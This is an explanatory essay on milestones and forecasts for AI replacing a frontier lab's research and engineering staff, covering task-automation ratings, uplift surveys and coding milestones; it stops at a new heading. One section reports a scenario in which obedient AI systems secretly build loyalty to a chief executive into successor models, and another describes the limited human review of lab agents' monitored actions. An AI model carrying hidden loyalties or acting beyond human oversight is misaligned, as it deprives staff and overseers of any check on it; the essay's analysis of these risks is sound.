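# When AI could replace the research and engineering staff of a frontier AI company: milestones and forecasts

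## What technical staff do at a frontier lab, and why it matters whether they can be replaced

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their technical staff are the researchers and engineers who design, train, test and run the models, and the labs are trying to get AI to do more and more of this work. If they succeed, a lab's leaders might eventually be able to keep building better models even if their technical staff left or were dismissed. Staff could then lose their jobs, and they would also lose most of their power to hold the leaders back by refusing to do work or by leaving.

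An AI model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. It requires compute, the processing power of very large numbers of specialised chips, which is so expensive that no lab can try everything its researchers think of. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, whereas a plain chatbot gives a single reply. AI R&D is the work of making better AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research in this work as well as capabilities research, so the workforce includes people who look for dangers in a model as well as those who make it more capable.

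### How a lab builds a model

Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They roughly follow Owen, who asked practitioners which parts of their work AI might take over (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, 2024).

Research starts with choosing a direction. A researcher may wonder whether a new training technique would improve performance, or what causes some odd behaviour in the current model, and somebody has to decide which of these ideas deserve compute. Skill at this is called research taste. AI has made some progress here. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and in some cases beat human experts. A research lead's job is much broader than the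 task in this experiment, which supplied both the ideas and the benchmarks for judging them.

Then someone has to turn the idea into an experiment, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. Coding agents have improved most at this part of the job. Launching the experiment can be as simple as starting a program. A large one has to run across many machines at once, and engineers monitor it so they can catch problems early, work out the cause, and correct the run before it wastes more compute. Chan and colleagues say this work relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and in March 2026 they found only limited data on how well AI does it.

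After a run, staff analyse the results, which usually suggests the next experiment. They also evaluate the finished model to learn its capabilities and the harm it could do. Security engineers protect the weights from theft and control who inside the company can use a version without safeguards. Other engineers serve the model, which means keeping it fast and reliable for users and restoring it when it fails.

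### Sixty-odd tasks on a scale from 0 to 5

Four stages are too coarse to show how far AI has got. In June 2026 Denain, Kwon and Ho of the research institute Epoch AI proposed a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. O\*NET is the US government's database describing about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. Its entry for computer scientists includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. They argued that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the length of coding task that an AI can finish, and so risk missing the parts of research that nobody has measured.

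Their list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, splits into monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. The three researchers split a task further wherever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and they took extra care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Then they rated each task by how much they thought current AI automates it:

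| Rating | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
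| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic has since rated its own work on this scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was at level 4, where a person still supervises, for 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area had reached level 5. Roughly two thirds was therefore at level 3, where a person still makes the decisions. These are one company's figures about itself, but taken at face value they show a very fast climb towards level 4.

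That supervision is already limited. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it goes through, and the monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a human. Staff presumably also look at the work their own agents return, but people can know only a small part of what so many agents do.

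Denain, Kwon and Ho name several limits to what any such list can show. The ratings are subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress could continue without people. Some tasks might simply disappear. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems may have other ways to share findings. New tasks can also appear. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may move towards checking whether AI has designed and run its experiments properly, work that hardly existed when people ran the experiments themselves.

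Another measure is uplift, which is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. Uplift for a worker and uplift for the whole enterprise can differ greatly. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold speedup of research labour as AI helping a company as much as having its employees run five times faster would. Research itself may speed up by less, because labour is only one input and experiments still have to wait for compute.

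METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that employees who used the company's best internal model estimated they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The gap may be partly because the first figure describes the newest model and the second covers a year. The first figure also comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are not good at guessing how long a job would have taken them some other way. The findings are also hard to check because,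 as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Even an accurate uplift figure of 12 would be little evidence about whether AI could replace technical staff, because it measures the output of a person and an AI working together. Without the person, output might fall by a twelfth or to nothing, and the uplift figure would be the same in both cases.

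### Why it matters whether a lab needs its staff

Staff whom a company needs can restrain its leaders. They can refuse to do a piece of work, or they can resign, and if enough of them resign together the work stops. They also see what goes on, so they can tell the board, the government or the press.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about what happens when leaders no longer need such people. The authors are mainly worried about someone seizing control of a state, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

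1. Even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers.
2. This dependence spreads power through society, because those people can withhold their work.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs, including the physical ones once robots are good enough.
4. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person or a small group, whereas a leader has to win the loyalty of human staff and then keep it.
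5. A leader with such a workforce no longer needs other people's cooperation, and strikes and civil disobedience may stop working.

AI could replace technical staff early at a frontier lab, because most of their work takes place at a computer and doesn't require robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a chief executive who has replaced the employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, without any other human knowing. Those models build the same loyalty into their successors, and the army later uses some of them. In a milder scenario from the same work, a lab trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management persuades the company that limits would harm productivity. Nobody is plotting anything yet, but the system will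 carry out orders that the engineers might have refused.

The argument requires AI that is obedient as well as capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. They recommend that labs train AI researchers to refuse to build in secret loyalties, which would do part of what a stubborn engineer does today. They also want security strong enough to withstand the lab's own senior executives. Both recommendations seem right, but for now the technical staff have to write the rules and maintain the security, so these safeguards would have to be in place before the staff lose their leverage.

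Chan and colleagues also worry that having far fewer researchers would leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. They add that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and presumably wrongdoing. However, AI systems leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them all day, which no human employee would tolerate. The logs could make a lab much easier to inspect, provided that someone other than its leaders can read them.

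AI could weaken the staff's check on a lab's leaders before it replaces every engineer. Suppose a lab needs a thousand people today but could get by with fifty if it had better AI. A leader who wanted to do something most of the staff would object to would then need only fifty willing people, who are much easier to find than a thousand.

### What staff pressure looked like in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the labs still badly needed their best researchers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported for Axios that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping company policy. Such researchers were so scarce that competition for them had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly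 criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition on "pacing the frontier".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among the company leaders calling for a slower pace.

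It is hard to tell how much of this the staff caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources said that executives were also reacting to political backlash and safety incidents. The best evidence for the staff's leverage is probably a remark by an OpenAI investor, who told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top talent. The leverage has limits, since a lab can manage without a few people. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though it could not at that time have managed without the whole group.

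The leverage sat with the few elite researchers whom every lab is bidding for. An AI that can replace an average engineer does little to weaken their position and may even make them worth more. On METR's evidence, AI was also furthest from replacing these researchers. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) includes a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

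### Three questions that people run together

When someone claims that AI will soon replace a lab's researchers, they could mean several things.

Task ratings and benchmarks help show how much of the work AI can do. It may be able to do one task alone and another only with supervision.

Whether AI can replace a lab's technical staff depends on how much progress would slow if they all left. A high share of automated tasks doesn't show that the lab could advance without them. Even if AI does 95% of the work, the lab may get no further than its current model if nobody is left who can rescue a failing training run.

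Whether the leaders can act without the technical staff also depends on the leaders' aims and on passwords, laws, boards and owners. A lab could be technically able to run without its researchers while its chief executive still lacks the authority to dismiss them. A leader who only wants to use the existing model could do without the staff much sooner than the other answers suggest, because serving a model takes far fewer people than building the next one.

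## Three thresholds for doing without people

One way to measure how much a lab depends on its technical staff is to estimate how much its progress would slow if they all vanished. AI researchers already use this kind of test informally. Several of those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said they would recognise automated AI research when "researchers are not needed anymore". Another would look for a tenfold uplift, but Anthropic's employees already report one, and the company still needs them.

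Ajeya Cotra of METR used removal tests to define three thresholds in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches adequacy in a sector once it can make some progress without people, however slowly. Farming is nowhere near this. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. AI reaches parity once losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing all the people would. At that point people are probably still better than AI at many important parts of the work. AI reaches supremacy once removing the people would speed the sector up. Chess is already like this, since a person who teams up with a chess program can hold their own against another program only by deferring to their partner on every move.

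Cotra had already proposed a test for full automation of AI R&D in her January predictions for Planned Obsolescence. Suppose that whichever AI company is in the lead fires all its technical staff. If its progress on relevant benchmarks slows by less than 25%, AI R&D counts as fully automated. She calls the figure arbitrary and places the result somewhat beyond parity. "Full" is a slightly misleading word for it, because she imagines researchers still setting broad goals, each worth years of work for a human team, while thousands of agents run the experiments. Those researchers would still be useful, but the lab would keep at least three quarters of its pace without them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), uses a stricter version in which firing everyone slows progress by only about 5%. (SWE is software engineering.)

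The same kind of test works for narrower or wider ranges of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an automated coder using a parity test for software engineering alone. Self-sufficient AI is a wider milestone, since it could also run the chip factories and power plants if every human were dead. A lab doesn't need to reach that milestone before it can dismiss its researchers.

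### Why the two losses don't add up to 100%

A lab that would lose 60% of its progress without AI could lose more than 40% without people, because people and AI make each other more productive and losing one removes some of the value of the other. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and they would fall by 100% without people, so the two losses add up to more than 190%. The total can also be less than 100%, if either workforce could do most of the job alone.

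The table applies these definitions to a frontier lab, using numbers invented only for illustration. In every row, 100 is the lab's pace at that stage with both its staff and its AI.

| Stage | Pace without AI | Pace without staff | Loss from removing AI | Loss from removing staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Adequacy | 60 | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| Parity | 30 | 45 | 70 | 55 |
| Full automation (25% test) | 10 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
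| Supremacy | 5 | 105 | 95 | none (a gain of 5) |

In the parity row, losing the AI would cut the lab's progress by 70%, while losing the staff would cut it by 55%. So AI can matter more to a lab than its researchers do even when the lab can't do without them.

A rule of thumb from METR helps explain how both losses can be so large. Rob Wiblin describes it in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). When a model succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of a certain length, it typically completes about a third of those tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. A lab can deal with the middle group by letting the model try again. Retrying doesn't help with the last group, so people have to do those tasks or the project must manage without them. AI could therefore do far more of the work than people do and still leave tasks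 that only people can do.

A lab can also reach parity while still depending heavily on its staff. For example, a lab has reached parity if losing its AI would slow its progress by 98% and losing its staff would slow it by 97%. And a lab could reach parity without any improvement in its AI. If engineers forget how to write code by hand, the lab's pace without AI falls, and that alone can be enough to bring it to parity.

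The 100 in each row is a different speed, because the lab presumably gets faster as its AI improves. Suppose that by parity the lab is moving four times as fast as today. Without its staff it would drop to 45% of that speed, which is still 1.8 times today's. Being faster than today would matter little to a chief executive racing a rival who has kept their staff, but one with no close rival might be quite happy with that pace.

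Someone applying the test also has to decide who and what to remove. Greenblatt compares firing the people with going back to the AI of 2020, and by people he means everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. That broad definition makes the test stricter, but it would also remove quite a few executives. Cotra's narrower version better fits a contest between leaders and staff, because the leaders stay, and some of them can do research themselves.

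### What the staff could still threaten

Once AI reaches adequacy, the staff can no longer stop research by all leaving together, only slow it down. At first they would still keep nearly all their bargaining power. At a pace of 5 (5% of normal), the lab would need twenty months to make one month's normal progress, and no leader would choose that over negotiating.

Parity compares the lab's progress without its staff to the progress the staff could make on their own, with as much compute as before but no advanced AI. Before parity the staff would progress faster than the lab, but after it the lab would be ahead, at 45 against their 30 in the table. Control of the AI would then be worth more than the loyalty of the whole research staff. Still, parity is probably the least useful of the thresholds for judging whether a leader will give in to the staff, because that depends mostly on how much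 the lab would slow without them.

Once a lab passes the 25% test, a leader could dismiss everyone and stay roughly competitive, at least for a while. Doing so would still set the lab back somewhat, so the leader would need a reason, such as saving on salaries or getting rid of people who object to a plan. At supremacy, people are holding the lab back, so the leader no longer needs such a reason, and even one who likes the staff would face competitive pressure to let them go.

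### Where AI research stands

Cotra thought in early 2026 that AI research had not reached adequacy. She expected that if teams of agents replaced all the people, the agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026), she identified research judgment and creativity as the remaining weakness.

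Cotra isn't sure of this, though. Agents can already run for a long time, start other agents, give them instructions and leave notes for them. Tens of thousands of them writing terrible code might push research forward a little over some years. In March she argued more carefully for taking the possibility seriously. Few projects are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a bug is an hour-long task, because teams break most big projects into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing and the rest doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project rely on an unwritten understanding of the whole, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. I think adequacy depends mainly on whether agents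 can do this splitting.

Agents already do most of the work by volume. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, or about 85% of the total. But agents can do most of the work and still be unable to continue without people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example of what could stop them: OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

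AI can make some progress alone on a small enough problem. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily and spending up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* reports that the two best models found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older ones found none. People had chosen the problem, written the starting code and decided how to score the result, so this is a long way from running a lab. The result still makes it easier to believe that a lab without people could progress at a pace slightly above zero, especially as newer models have come out since.

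There is better evidence on what a lab would lose without its AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, and that METR attributes about 80% of the increase to the company's use of its own AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) If last year's pace was 1 and this year's is 2, removing the AI's share of the increase leaves 1.2, so Anthropic would lose about 40% of its current pace. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, which gives a loss of 18% to 53%. The true loss is probably somewhat higher than this method suggests, because AI was already helping a year ago.

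OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports something closer to a parity test. The company asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. In a separate question about the team's compute, the median was 30%. A headcount answer near 100% would suggest parity, so OpenAI seems to be some way short of it. The comparison is rough because respondents may have pictured losing their least useful colleagues, and a team can rely on earlier work for three months.

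Nobody has run the test that would detect adequacy because, Cotra argues, no lab would bother to hand its research over to AI that could only just manage it. In the invented table, a lab would have to give up 95% of its progress to learn that AI could sustain the other 5% alone. AI could therefore pass the adequacy threshold without anyone noticing, and staff might still believe they could stop the lab when they no longer could.

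Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. She thought parity could come a couple of years after that, and that supremacy would follow within another year. She expected the last step to be quick because at parity a lab would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The speed of that step depends on how much they could achieve with the same chips, since they would all be waiting for experiments to run.

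Readers can overestimate these waits when forecasters publish only a median date for each milestone. The gap between two median dates is usually longer than the wait the forecaster expects once the earlier milestone arrives, because each step has some chance of taking a very long time and those chances accumulate from one step to the next. Greenblatt's medians for parity and for AI that beats the top experts in every field are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, his median for the remaining wait is only about 1.75 years.

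Cotra's estimates also predate METR's work at Anthropic. In November, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one. Her remark suggests that she might now expect shorter gaps, but it doesn't mean that AI research has reached adequacy, because a lab can move that fast and still be unable to continue if its staff walked out.

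### Hard cases

Real walkouts are usually partial, but all these definitions concern losing the entire staff. Losing half the staff could slow progress by much less than half. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 50 times as many staff as a normal one, all world-class and working 50 times as fast, and guesses that it would progress only about 20 times as quickly. If progress rises as a fixed power of the amount of labour, getting 20 times the progress from 2,500 times the labour implies that halving the labour would slow progress by about 23%. This is a crude calculation from a guess about a far larger workforce. Even so, a lab today might lose half its staff and slow by less than 25% with very little help from AI, so a test of whether AI can replace the staff has to remove everyone.

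The effect of losing half the staff would also depend heavily on which half left. But as long as each person does more good than harm, losing some of them can't slow a lab more than losing them all. So once a lab passes the 25% test, a walkout of any size would slow it by less than a quarter.

The ceiling applies only to the lab's own pace, and staff who leave may join a rival. A lab might be six months ahead of a competitor moving at the same speed. If all its staff left at parity, it would move at 45% of the competitor's pace and lose its lead in about eleven months. At full automation, it would move at 80% of the competitor's pace and keep its lead for two and a half years. Both figures assume that the competitor gains nothing from the departing staff, but at parity it would gain a lot. Later, if the competitor had equally good AI, extra researchers would add little, so threatening to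 defect would give staff less leverage. Their knowledge of the old lab's secret methods might still be valuable, however good the AI was.

A slowdown might not show up for a year, because the staff would leave behind half-finished training runs and a stock of ideas. The AI could work through these before anyone saw that it had no good ideas of its own. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee raises a similar worry about chip factories. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her test for AI R&D sets no time limit,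 but to be informative it would have to run for at least one full generation of models, from the first ideas to a finished model. A shorter test would partly measure work the staff had done before they left. A leader who judged by the first three months could dismiss people and find out too late that the lab needed them.

The definitions are hardest to apply to a lab that still needs a few people. Suppose a lab with a thousand technical staff could dismiss 980 of them and keep 90% of its pace, but would stop if the last twenty left. By Cotra's definitions it hasn't even reached adequacy, yet 980 people could lose their jobs, and with them any say over what the lab does. Cotra expects a similarly confusing period on the way to self-sufficient AI. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January that it won't be clear then how irreplaceable the few remaining humans are. In her conversation with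 Lee, she suggests weaker milestones that would help, based on how many people the AI still needs and how much expertise they must have. For a lab, their expertise matters at least as much as their number. The leader can replace twenty people who only approve what the AI recommends, but if the last twenty are the only ones who can rescue a failing training run, they can still stop the lab by leaving.

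## Superhuman coder and automated coder

Forecasters often give coding its own milestone because frontier labs spend more human labour on it than on deciding which experiments to run, and because AI agents have improved most at it. The two best-known coding milestones are the superhuman coder and the automated coder. A lab with a superhuman coder would have almost no use for its engineers' coding. The automated coder is a less demanding milestone, and a lab that reached it might still be much less productive without that coding.

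### Thirty times as many, thirty times as fast

The superhuman coder is the main milestone in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by how long a task takes, so the agents don't have to write or think 30 times as fast. The agents must be able to handle the coding in every researcher's speciality.

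For a lab with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what the best engineer does in a month. Together they would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that engineer.

The definition of a superhuman coder covers carrying out experiments, but not coming up with them or deciding which matter most. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier lab, but their definition doesn't require it.

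### Why the forecasters switched to a weaker milestone

The main milestone in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff. An AI meets this standard if a lab of December 2025 could remove all its human coders, let the AI use 5% of its compute, and still move as fast as it would have with its human coders and no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a choice, saying that a lab has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

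The two wordings can give different dates for the milestone. If engineers forget how to code by hand, the milestone comes sooner under the layoff version but not under the December test, which holds the human side of the comparison fixed. A company choosing whom to lay off would also count the salaries it saved, so it might prefer the AI even if the AI were slightly slower.

The forecasters call the automated coder the weaker milestone because it demands less efficiency. It only has to match the coders a lab already has, not outproduce them hundreds of times over. They have said little about why they switched to it, beyond finding it more appropriate. A good reason may be that, in their model, as coding gets faster, a lab spends more of its time waiting for the compute to run its experiments, so further improvements in coding matter less. A lab with 180,000 extra engineers would leave most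 of them idle, so reaching that number matters less than reaching the point where AI alone can do as much coding as people alone.

| | Superhuman coder | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| What AI alone must match | A coding staff as good as the lab's best engineer, 30 times as large and 30 times as fast | The lab's existing coders working without AI |
| Share of compute it may use | 5% | 5% |
| What people still have to do | Come up with ideas and set priorities | The same, and possibly a good deal of engineering |
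| Harm to coding if the engineers leave | Little or none | Possibly severe |

### How a lab can pass the milestone and still need its engineers

Suppose a lab's engineers, working without AI, can produce one unit of software a month, and its AI, working without engineers, can also produce one. Together they might produce four, because each engineer directs many agents and helps the ones that get stuck. This lab has reached parity in software engineering, so it has an automated coder. Its software output would still fall by three quarters if the engineers left. Research would probably slow by less, since it also depends on compute, but a leading lab with a close rival would still work hard to keep its engineers.

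A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineers can, in a thirtieth of the time, so engineers don't need to step in to finish its coding work.

A leader who wants to dismiss the engineers would need something between the two. Lifland and Jurkovic describe an intermediate stage on the way to the superhuman coder, when AI can do a frontier lab's actual software projects at roughly human cost and speed. They then allow another six or seven months, at the 2024 rate of progress, for it to become 30 times as fast and cheap enough to run in the required numbers. A lab that could afford enough copies could do without most of its engineers before then. It might still need some of them to deal with failures, because the intermediate stage requires only 80% reliability on tasks that take people about a month.

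It is also hard to say who counts as a coder, because many people at a lab both write code and decide what to try. The test only takes away their coding, so a lab could pass it and still lose much of its research by laying these people off, because it would lose their ideas too.

### Who decides what to code

AI Futures Project treats research taste as a separate skill that includes learning from the results of experiments. If a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training data would make a model better at mathematics, an automated coder could build ten versions of the experiment overnight. Someone still has to decide whether mathematics is the right thing to work on, which of the ten versions gets the compute, and whether a small gain in a small model is likely to carry over to a large one, and neither coding milestone requires AI to make these decisions.

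Choosing which experiments to run becomes more important as coding takes less work, because a lab that can build far more experiments than it can run depends on whoever is good at choosing them. But choosing experiments takes fewer people than building them.

AI might leave people even less than that. AI Futures Project compared the two skills in its model and found that, with one set of assumptions, AI would have the research taste of a median lab researcher by the time it sped up coding tenfold. That relationship is a guess, since nobody has a good way to measure taste over time. But if it's about right, the people a lab still needed after automating coding would come mostly from the better half of its researchers.

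### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

In a November 2026 survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the automated coder. The survey sampled 101 members of the research division, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

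The survey question covers only three months. It also differs from the milestone's question in several other ways, which don't all shift the answer in the same direction.

- It is about teams. A team that loses 40% of its members can still ask for help elsewhere in the company. If every engineer leaves, nobody is there to ask.
- A team may include people who mainly choose and interpret experiments, so giving up headcount means losing more than coders.

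- OpenAI asked about *frontier* agents. Some respondents may have assumed that they would keep last year's agents either way, and would have given up more to avoid losing AI altogether.
- The respondents use the agents but don't pay for them. At list prices the median researcher's usage reached $2,400 a day in October, which an executive would have to weigh against salaries.

Executives might also have different concerns from researchers. Most people dislike the idea of trading away their colleagues, but a leader who expects some of the staff to obstruct a plan may be glad to see them go. So a leader's figure could be higher than 40% even if the leader agreed with the researchers about how useful the agents were.

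In a smaller OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than have help from a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). This looks far more dramatic than the 40% result, but the two are compatible. The poll was about one assistant for one researcher, who would still direct the work, and a team can do without one engineer much more easily than it can do without all of them.

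In May 2026 METR published a survey that helps interpret OpenAI's. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth with it (value). One of the three value questions was how many copies of themselves, without access to AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median speed-up was 3x, while the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

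The OpenAI answer can be converted into the same units. If researchers would accept losing at most 40% of their team to keep the agents, then 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without, so each person is worth about 1.7 times as much with agents. That is in the middle of METR's range, even though OpenAI's researchers were using much newer models, but far below the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported. Someone who believed that figure and took it as a measure of value should be willing to give up 92% of the team.

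Anthropic may be further ahead, but METR's distinction probably explains part of the gap. People with fast agents take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken days to build by hand, so the measured speed-up is huge, even though the dashboard adds little to the project. The value of the work matters far more than this speed-up for the automated coder milestone, because a lab choosing between its engineers and its AI would not care about losing the dashboards.

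METR's respondents may still have overestimated how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the effect of AI on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

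METR also asked respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence because an AI model guessed the respondents' salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and most of the benefit of an employee's productivity goes to the employer. It suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking the tools away from some people for a month. A lab could do something similar for this milestone by asking its executives, team by team, whether they would rather lose the engineers or the AI.

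### Code that an AI can check for itself

Some engineers will become replaceable well before others. Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify from those that aren't, and this distinction is probably the best guide to the order.

When a task is easy to verify, the AI can write a set of tests, attempt the task, fix the code where tests fail, and repeat for as long as the budget lasts. It can have several other agents write tests too, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the project. The AI still makes silly mistakes, but it finds and fixes them. Labs can also use tasks like these in training, because a computer can score the results.

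Greenblatt finds that AI performance drops most between tasks the AI can check as it works and tasks only the lab can check, so being able to score a task in training is not enough by itself. The further drop for tasks that are hard for anyone to check is smaller. In early 2026, he estimated that the longest tasks AI could finish half the time were around 20 times as long for easily verified work that needed no new ideas as on METR's standard tests.

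He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing instructions and gave some reminders along the way, and the agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, but on one project the agents seemed to match or beat an established commercial program in some respects. He also gave them an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They had few good ideas, were bad at deciding which ones to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

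Little of a lab's work is as easy to verify as the software projects. Greenblatt's examples of work that does qualify include building internal tools to a clear specification and writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment, which the agent can check against a slower version known to be correct. Optimising a full-scale training run mostly doesn't qualify, because checking whether a change is safe may require a great deal of compute. He also thinks systems that run across many machines are harder to build through small corrections.

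So the people who build tools and implement other people's designs should become replaceable first, and the people who keep the largest training runs working should be among the last. OpenAI's success rates only loosely fit this order. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for the code that serves models to users, although the speed of serving code is easy to measure. The rate for serving code may be lower because a change that passes every test can still break a live service, or because researchers give agents harder serving tasks than infrastructure tasks.

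If the order is roughly right, a leader could dismiss a large share of the engineers but would still need the rest to train a new model.

### FutureSearch's objection

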